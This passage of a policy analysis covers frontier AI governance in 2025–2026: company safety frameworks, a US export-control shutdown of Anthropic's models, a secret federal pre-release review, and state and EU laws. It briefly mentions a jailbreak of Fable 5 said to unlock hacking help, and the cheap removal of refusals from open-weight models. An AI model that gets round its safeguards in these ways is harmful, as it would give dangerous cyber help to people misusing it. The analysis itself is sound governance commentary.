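- If it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell.

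Neither promise applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when Anthropic would be under the most pressure to go ahead. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases that the promises don't cover. Its argument about the least careful developers setting the pace is strongest in this situation, so the gap is deliberate. The world might gain little from a pause if the rival would carry on regardless, but if a pause would lead governments or customers to put pressure on the rival, Anthropic has given up a useful commitment.

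Other changes gave outsiders more to examine. Anthropic must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic removes information that readers would need to judge the risk from a report on one of the most advanced models, it must have outsiders review the report. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose Anthropic's directors, has also been able to demand an outside review. But in July the company limited the complete report, which all staff with ordinary clearance could previously see, to a group of at least 200 employees. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Most staff still see a version with little removed.

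If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly on the grounds that other companies' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This comes close to a binding limit because the chief executive can't decide alone. However, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy, so it could remove the Trust's veto without the Trust's agreement.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

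OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. The company must also judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit that it is lowering its safeguards, and keep them stronger than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when it came out.

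The clause requires OpenAI to admit the change publicly, which is better than a silent adjustment. But OpenAI only has to keep its safeguards stronger than that rival's, which is a very low minimum if the rival has almost none. The condition about overall risk is more demanding, though OpenAI judges for itself whether it has been met.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs, as one of the framework's main risks. It argued that the problem needed solutions across society and didn't meet the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI made AI's ability to improve itself a separate category.

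OpenAI had written in its Preparedness Framework that if a model reached the Critical level, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical in hacking, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and stopped many research projects involving Astra or hacking until they could meet a stricter security standard.

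On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it released the model with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

OpenAI's published commitment probably contributed to an expensive pause, even though nobody could have enforced it. OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, including the Hugging Face break-in, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions both the commitment and the break-in. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI did everything it had promised, because it hadn't defined what "halt further development" covered and it described pausing only particular pieces of work.

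OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August, after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A company that rewrites a rule while the rule is restricting it may have learned something important, or may simply want to remove the restriction. Readers can judge which only if OpenAI publishes the old and new versions side by side with its reasons.

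### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

When Google DeepMind judges whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable, it can take into account whether other public models are as capable and have weaker safeguards. It can also accept a lower level of security for a model's weights if that level matches what others apply to similar models. Its reason for considering rivals is that some protections do little for society unless every relevant company adopts them. Unlike OpenAI, it doesn't promise to announce when a comparison with rivals has changed the outcome.

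The latest update to Google DeepMind's framework, in April 2026, mostly made it stricter. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (frontierrisk) describes two main changes. The company now assesses and reduces some risks before they become severe, and it applies stronger security, including protection against insiders, to models that people could misuse. Anthropic had made its own rules less strict in May 2025, when it excluded sophisticated insiders from the security standard it put into effect that month. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be capable of stealing the model.

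The table compares the three frameworks. Changes are since the start of 2025.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend it | The board, after consulting the Trust | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it doesn't name |
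| Main loosening | No longer promises to keep its own risk acceptable whatever rivals do | Can lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker; no longer tracks persuasion | Nothing comparable in the 2026 update |
| Main tightening | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | Tracks AI self-improvement separately | Acts on some risks earlier; stronger security |

None of the three companies needs an outside body to approve an amendment. Anthropic promises to publish a new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed. That is more than Altman promised for OpenAI's principles, but it still allows Anthropic to give notice on the same day as the change.

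### Whether companies keep their commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the US government from 2023 onwards, such as having their models tested before release. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

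The researchers used only what companies had made public, so a company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about how it did so can score zero. The scores are therefore better evidence of openness than of conduct. They still matter, because outsiders have little reason to rely on a commitment that nobody can check.

Companies sometimes report their own failures. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) listed four ways it had fallen short of its policy in the first year. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests hadn't used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, and one group of tests wasn't designed to provide the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in every case.

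Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing these lapses, since outsiders could hardly have found most of them. But it dealt with three of the four partly by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It argued, plausibly, that rushing tests made them worse. A critic could reply that the company had moved the deadline after missing it. Readers can judge for themselves because both the lapse and the change are on the published record.

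A commitment of computing power should be easier to measure, but only the company has the figures. Harvey relays a New Yorker investigation into an OpenAI team that worked on the most extreme risks from AI. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of its computing power, but the team reportedly got far less, and OpenAI dissolved it before it finished its work.

Anthropic now says it will pay an outside party to check, roughly once a year, whether it has followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer will not assess whether the company's decisions were good. An amendment can take effect the day Anthropic publishes it, so the reviewer could also find full compliance in a year when the company changed a rule it was about to break.

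## The US government's restrictions and secret review in 2026

Anthropic can amend its own safety policy, but it could not lift the limit that the US government imposed in June 2026. Officials used export-control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, although the models' weights had not left the United States. That summer they also designed a review for unreleased models and kept its terms secret.

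### The nineteen-day shutdown

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary review of new models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off for everyone |
| 26 June | Commerce lets selected US institutions use Mythos 5 |
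| 30 June | Commerce removes the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring access |

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that later sued for the government's records, says Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Both models were off by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*.

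The order applied to foreigners, but Anthropic couldn't separate them from its other users in one evening. An email address and a payment card don't reveal citizenship. Checking locations wouldn't have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners in the United States, such as people working there on visas. It treated permanent residents like citizens, so Anthropic would have needed to check immigration papers as well as passports. Some users were also employees of business customers, and Anthropic never dealt with them directly.

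Two weeks later Lutnick wrote again, finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The exemption covered a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable and came back later than Mythos 5, even though it had more safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted the safeguards.

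On 30 June the Commerce Department removed the remaining controls. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Hadas Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

### Two accounts of the trigger

The government acted on a warning from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. An Amazon researcher had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, told officials about it.

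Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. In his view, the jailbreak gave users something close to a cyber weapon, and the order was a reluctant last resort. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns.

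Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find. It argued that if every company had to withdraw models on these grounds, almost all new releases would stop. It wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that Congress had set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence.

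The two accounts differ on how much the jailbreak unlocked and on whether Anthropic refused to act. Anthropic later added a classifier that blocks the technique, which shows that the weakness was worth fixing but not that fixing it required a worldwide shutdown. Only the people in the conversations know what, if anything, Anthropic refused to do, and Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern.

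Critics also asked why only Anthropic received an order. EFF, a digital rights group, pointed out that other models with similar hacking abilities faced only a voluntary scheme. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had already fallen out with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the controls. Two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, so its worry about hacking wasn't confined to one company, though this was a request rather than an order.

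### Whether using a model means exporting it

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that it now needs a licence for something it could previously do without one. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but an order covering every foreigner in the world had no precedent.

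Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

To defend the order, the government would first have to show that the export rules cover the models. The rules cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Lutnick didn't say which controlled items Fable and Mythos helped people to make or use. Mayer Brown says Commerce had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or code, as controlled technology.

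The government would also have to show that using a model counts as exporting it. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. However, someone who uses a hosted model receives its answers, not its weights. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on them since.

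Finally, the cited powers would have to extend to foreigners everywhere. The military intelligence provision applies to particular countries, but the order also covered Canadians and Britons.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* focuses on the second step and finds the government's position a considerable stretch. The government's best reply is that distillation may let a foreign laboratory extract the technology from the model's answers alone. The essay counters that programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

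Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and calls its authority plausible. He suggests that some answers, such as instructions that help an adversary carry out a cyberattack, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous ones, so on this theory the legal question depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Rozenshtein thinks controls on the weights would have a stronger legal basis. But for a hosted model they would affect only the developer's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

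In January the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled technology. Critics of the order take this as evidence that Commerce didn't already have the power. This is suggestive but not decisive, because legislators also pass bills to clarify existing powers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, saying the shutdown threatened its existence. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court settled the matter, so Commerce could send another developer the same kind of letter, and that developer would have no ruling to rely on.

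In November BIS extended export controls to remote use of advanced chips. The rule mainly targets companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries, which could otherwise rent American chips in data centres elsewhere. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as a significant exception to the bureau's guidance on cloud computing. Commerce has a firmer legal basis for the rule than it had in June, because much of the rule applies to chips that do cross borders. The rule doesn't classify using a hosted model as an export. It also formally removes a Biden-era control on the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The administration had never enforced that control, but it was the only published rule that dealt directly with model weights.

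### Executive Order 14409

Trump had signed the executive order ten days before Commerce restricted Anthropic's models. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each new model, but he postponed the signing after companies complained of overregulation, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The signed version allows up to 30 days.

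*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that defends civilian networks to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They were to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department. The NSA's director decides whether a particular model is above the threshold.

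A developer can then voluntarily ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose trusted partners who will receive the model early. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so a developer that also gives them a few weeks' head start could keep everyone else waiting for well over a month.

The order can't compel a developer to take part, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing one. It also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer can't use it to challenge the NSA's decision, nor can a company left off a partner list use it to be added. The tests it calls for measure hacking ability, not the potential for biological misuse, which may cause the damage that society is slowest to repair.

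The ban on licensing limits only what officials can set up under that section and leaves their other powers unchanged. On 12 June, for example, the Commerce Department required a licence under export law without relying on the executive order.

### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline and presented it to selected companies at the White House three days later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia took part. The administration decided not to publish it, so most of what the public knows about it comes from people who attended.

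Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies conduct the review and want models that are close to release. During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs, and employees have only limited access to them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean that a developer's own staff might have to stop using the model. If so, the framework would also apply to internal use, which most proposed rules neglect.

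The framework leaves out open-weight models and says that nothing in it restricts them after release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3. A voluntary scheme depends on companies wanting to stay on good terms with Washington, and Chinese laboratories have little reason to want that.

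This explains why Chinese models are exempt, but not why American ones are. Testing before release is the last chance to stop open weights from spreading, so an optional review would be most useful for the models that the framework leaves out. Officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, 2026, in *SCOOP*), so they may have noticed the gap.

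The exemption spares open-weight developers a delay, but not all of them welcome it. Some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that the government appears to have approved.

### Secrecy or published criteria

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross makes the administration's case for flexibility in The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He said formal regulation would strangle innovation and "would be obsolete 48 hours after" it had gone through the necessary process. AI changes quickly enough to make this a serious point.

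There are also security arguments for secrecy. If officials published their tests, developers could train models on the answers, and the scores would be much less informative. Published thresholds might also help an adversary work out what the NSA can measure and which abilities it fears most.

In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and that some technical details should stay classified. She points out that export rules have published limits for decades, such as the key length at which encryption needs a licence, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She thinks developers, their customers and members of Congress should be able to answer five questions about the framework.

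1. **What makes a model subject to review?** She would keep the tests classified and publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, so that a developer could predict the answer before training ends.
2. **How long can the review last?** There should be a fixed maximum, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.
3. **Who chooses the organisations that get early access?** About 100 had it by August, and nobody had published the criteria.
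4. **What can a developer do about a wrong decision?** The government should give written reasons, with narrow security redactions, and allow an appeal to a different authority.
5. **What will the public learn, and when?** At a minimum, officials should publish yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, how long each review took and what they decided.

By separating tests from thresholds, De Mooy answers most of the security argument. An adversary gains little from reading that a review begins when a model can break into well-defended software without help, and OpenAI already publishes a similar level in its own framework. China's commerce ministry published numerical thresholds for its proposed export controls and invited comments. Chinese laboratories also can't use a threshold to avoid a review that doesn't apply to them. American developers could keep their models just below a published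 threshold, and De Mooy admits that this is possible with a limit on training computation. She would use such a limit only as a first screen, alongside tests of what the model can do.

Cairncross's argument about speed is a reason to avoid a slow procedure for changing the rules, but not a reason to avoid publishing them. Officials could post each new version of a voluntary framework on the day they adopted it, as Anthropic does with its safety policy.

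On 9 September, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group, to the free-market R Street Institute. They accepted that the government might keep some portions confidential, but wanted to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that Congress needs these to write its own rules, and that sharing them only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and lead to regulatory capture.

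Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that officials left most smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings. Companies that attended know what to submit, how securely to store it and roughly how much time to allow, while the rest have to decide whether to volunteer without knowing what that involves. Most small firms are little affected, because their models are probably too weak to qualify. The exclusion is a bigger problem for a new competitor near the frontier, and for a security company that wants to be a trusted partner but doesn't know the criteria.

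The non-profit Protect Democracy filed a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, disputing that the framework is a security secret. It asked for the framework's text, its legal basis and the names of the participants. The executive order classifies only the tests, and officials have already shown the framework to private companies. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports the White House's position that it has legitimate reasons to withhold parts of the evaluation, but that position doesn't explain why it has withheld the rest.

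Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the outcome of a review, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted Astra for review and found the process "productive", but customers can't tell from this whether the reviewers found anything or whether OpenAI changed the model as a result.

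The government's measures look different depending on whether one asks if they were binding, if officials explained them and if anyone could appeal.

| Measure | Was it binding? | Was it explained? | Could anyone appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of 12 June | Yes, in law | Poorly: the letter gave no details, and officials gave their reasons to the press afterwards | Anthropic could seek a licence or sue. A customer did sue, but the case ended without a ruling |
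| Partial access from 26 June | Yes: it fixed who could use Mythos 5 | Partly: Lutnick mentioned safeguards but not how he chose the partners | No published route for organisations left off the list |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | No, though refusing may be costly | Partly: the order is public and the framework is secret | No, but a developer can decline to take part |

Developers are less free to decline the review than the table suggests. A developer that skips it knows that Commerce can send it a letter on a Friday evening. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Nolan that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. De Mooy thinks companies have probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying. Lutnick claimed to have "approved" Fable 5 four weeks after an order that disclaimed any licensing power, which gives some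 support to both views.

### Changes since September

The administration has since shifted towards asking companies to check themselves. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page White House accord with Trump, who described the approach as self-policing. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their models in training and in use, and to have both an internal team and outsiders check the controls. In October Trump set up a task force of senior officials, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

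The accord is easier to judge than the framework because the public knows what the companies promised. But the accord is voluntary, and each company chooses its own auditor. Outsiders will learn whether the audits found problems only if the companies publish the results or somebody leaks them.

A government laboratory could fill some of this gap by publishing its own tests, as CAISI did when it assessed GLM-5.2 in the summer. It then stopped publishing, and in August members of Congress began asking why. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre has a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that the centre's staff had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to a White House office. Some observers hope that this will bring the centre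 more money and influence, while critics fear that officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

On 3 December the White House and the six companies agreed on dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they aim to have an independent committee of each company's board review that company's compliance.

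## What existing laws require before a release

Developers' legal duties when they release a frontier model come from three American states and the European Union, while the federal review of new models and the White House accord are voluntary. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

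None of these laws requires official approval before a release. The state laws mostly make developers explain what they are doing. The Commission can go further and have a model taken off the European market.

### Who has to comply

The three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Every developer of such a model has some duties, but most apply only to large developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

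The EU Act covers anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, regardless of location or revenue. It adds stricter duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the states' threshold.

If ChinaTalk is right that no released Chinese model comes close to 10²⁶ operations, none of the three state laws covers the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, however many Americans download them. Both models may be above the European threshold.

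### What the states make developers publish

The other two laws are based on SB 53, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces most of its text. Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds the company uses to recognise a dangerous model, how it reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model, and how it protects unreleased weights.

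By the day of each release, the developer must also publish a transparency report on the model. A large developer's report must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details, but where it safely can, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why.

Developers report some information only to officials. Every three months, large developers normally send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state's public records law doesn't cover these reports, so the public will see only anonymised yearly totals of the incidents.

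New York's final RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) copies most of this but makes parts of it stricter. Developers must describe their practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. A large developer also can't develop, release or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but nothing about the model's safety. The law doesn't require the developer to wait for a reply.

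Illinois has a similar filing rule. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the audits and the duty to have a framework do not start until 2028.

The state laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Hacking counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The definition therefore seems to exclude a criminal directing a model step by step to break into hospitals, although that kind of misuse was a main reason for restricting Mythos Preview. The leading companies do assess this risk, but these laws don't clearly require it.

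The definition also includes a test of marginal risk, which excludes information that people could already get in a similar form from a source that isn't another general-purpose AI model. A developer can't use this exclusion to dismiss a danger on the grounds that a rival's chatbot already gives the same instructions. This is stricter than the company frameworks that let a developer take rivals' weaker safeguards into account.

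### The ban that New York dropped

New York's legislature originally passed a much stronger bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). It would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The attorney general could have asked a court to block a release, and fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

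The final Act contains no such ban. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced the text with one close to California's law. The new version drops the court orders and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, but it doesn't affect remedies under other laws.

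A month before Hochul signed the original bill, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the ban because it gave the public recourse against careless companies. Hochul's objection has some force, since a developer can't easily tell in advance what a court would call unreasonable and might hold back a useful model to be safe. But the ban would have been most valuable for open weights, because a fine can't undo their release.

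### What the European Commission can do

Under the EU AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, secure the models and report serious incidents. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists hacking, biological weapons and loss of control among the dangers the Commission has in mind.

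A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, though they write the criteria themselves. Most leading Western developers have signed the Code, but Meta has refused, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*.

Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, confirms that this power took effect on 2 August, along with the powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that evaluations can take place before release, but a developer doesn't have to wait for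 one. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

The Commission began with milder measures. In late August its AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models for information about safety. It also wrote to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

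Dagens PS cites an estimate that about 35 staff supervise the most powerful models under the EU's AI Act, when the job probably needs more than 150. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
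| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Can officials stop or reverse a release? | No | No, but releasing without a filing is unlawful | No, but releasing without a filing is unlawful | Yes: they can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a new office for filings | Attorney general, and the emergency agency for filings | The Commission, through its AI Office |
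| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The fines differ greatly. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine is €600 million. A company that releases a model in New York without filing its statement owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 after a year, plus any unpaid fees.

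### How the laws treat open weights

The state laws apply to both open-weight and closed models and require the same paperwork from their developers. They define deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, which includes publishing its weights.

Duties that apply after release suit open-weight models poorly. A developer must report an incident once it knows enough to believe one has happened, but it can't see what people do with their own copies of a model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes a proposed clause that would have let developers describe the limits of their knowledge when reporting on models modified by an unconnected third party. The final Act omits this clause and doesn't say how hard a developer must look for problems with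 modified copies.

Someone who alters a downloaded model usually has no duties under these laws. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. A person who spends a few hundred dollars removing a downloaded model's refusals and then posts the result uses far less than that.

The EU exempts open models from some requirements. If a provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use under a free and open-source licence, it doesn't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for businesses that build on the model. It still needs a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. A licence that bans commercial use doesn't qualify.

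The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The states' threshold is at least ten times the level above which the EU presumes systemic risk, so a developer that all four laws cover can't normally use the exemption.

The recall power is also less effective against open weights. The Commission can make a provider take down its download page and stop offering the model in Europe, but it can't make the provider delete other people's copies. Hochul is considering requiring emergency shutdown switches, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). A developer couldn't use such a switch on copies that people run themselves.

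### When a company's own promise becomes enforceable

The states require large developers to follow their own frameworks, but don't tell them which models are too dangerous to release. Suppose a company's framework commits it not to publish the weights of any model that can build working attacks on updated browsers. Its tests show that a new model can do this, and it publishes the weights anyway. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and has to prove only that the company made the commitment and broke it, not that anyone was harmed. If the company had claimed to be following its framework, that could be a second violation. GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) includes the penalty clause.

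OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level may have been easier to enforce in August 2026 than it seemed. If the promise was part of the framework OpenAI published under SB 53, California could have asked a court whether OpenAI had kept it by pausing some of its training.

A company can get around the duty in several ways, most obviously by amending its framework. All three states allow this, provided that the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a significant change. A company could therefore change its rule, publish the weights the next day and explain the change three weeks later. Anthropic has promised to publish new versions of its policy by the day they take effect, which is stricter than the law requires.

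A company can't cure a breach by amending its framework after the release. It also has to publish its transparency report by release day, summarising the steps it took under the framework, so a sudden change would be hard to hide. But the states don't require the company's justification for a change to be good, and no official has to accept it.

A company can also write a framework that it would be almost impossible to break. The laws list the subjects a framework must cover but don't require the company to set a level of danger at which it will refuse to release a system. The attorney general would struggle to prove a violation of wording as loose as Google DeepMind's "acceptable level". A company could also put its firmest promises in a separate voluntary policy, which the duty to comply may not cover. Finally, it could break its framework and pay the fine. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of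 a year's revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework.

The audits in Illinois should make it harder for a company to break its promises unnoticed. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied, and must describe and explain any significant deviations. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. But the auditor doesn't judge whether a release was safe, and a yearly audit may come months after the weights are public.

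The state laws therefore create limits that are only partly binding, because a company can still remove them on its own. In the EU, if a provider offers safety commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision, and the provider can't then drop them by publishing a new version of its policy.

### One release under four laws

A hypothetical American company with $2 billion in revenue has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations, signed the Code of Practice, and plans to publish the weights on 15 January 2027.

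- In California, it must check the release against its published framework and publish the transparency report by 15 January. If the framework rules out the release, the company has to amend it first or break the law.
- In New York, it must file its disclosure statement and pay its share of the costs. It also needs a public framework with the detail that the state requires, and a transparency report.
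- In Illinois, it must file a separate statement with the state's emergency management agency and pay another fee. The transparency report must include its risk summaries in a form that computers can read. The company doesn't yet need an Illinois framework or an audit.
- In the EU, it should have notified the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model would pass 10²⁵ operations, probably long before training ended. It must appoint a representative in the EU, test the model, reduce the systemic risks and protect the weights from theft until publication. It also needs the technical documentation, the copyright policy and the training summary. Because it signed the Code, it must normally give the AI Office a safety report by release day.

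One well-designed document could serve as the transparency report in all three states, and the company doesn't need anyone to approve it. If the paperwork is in order and the framework permits the release, the company can publish the weights on 15 January without hearing from any official.

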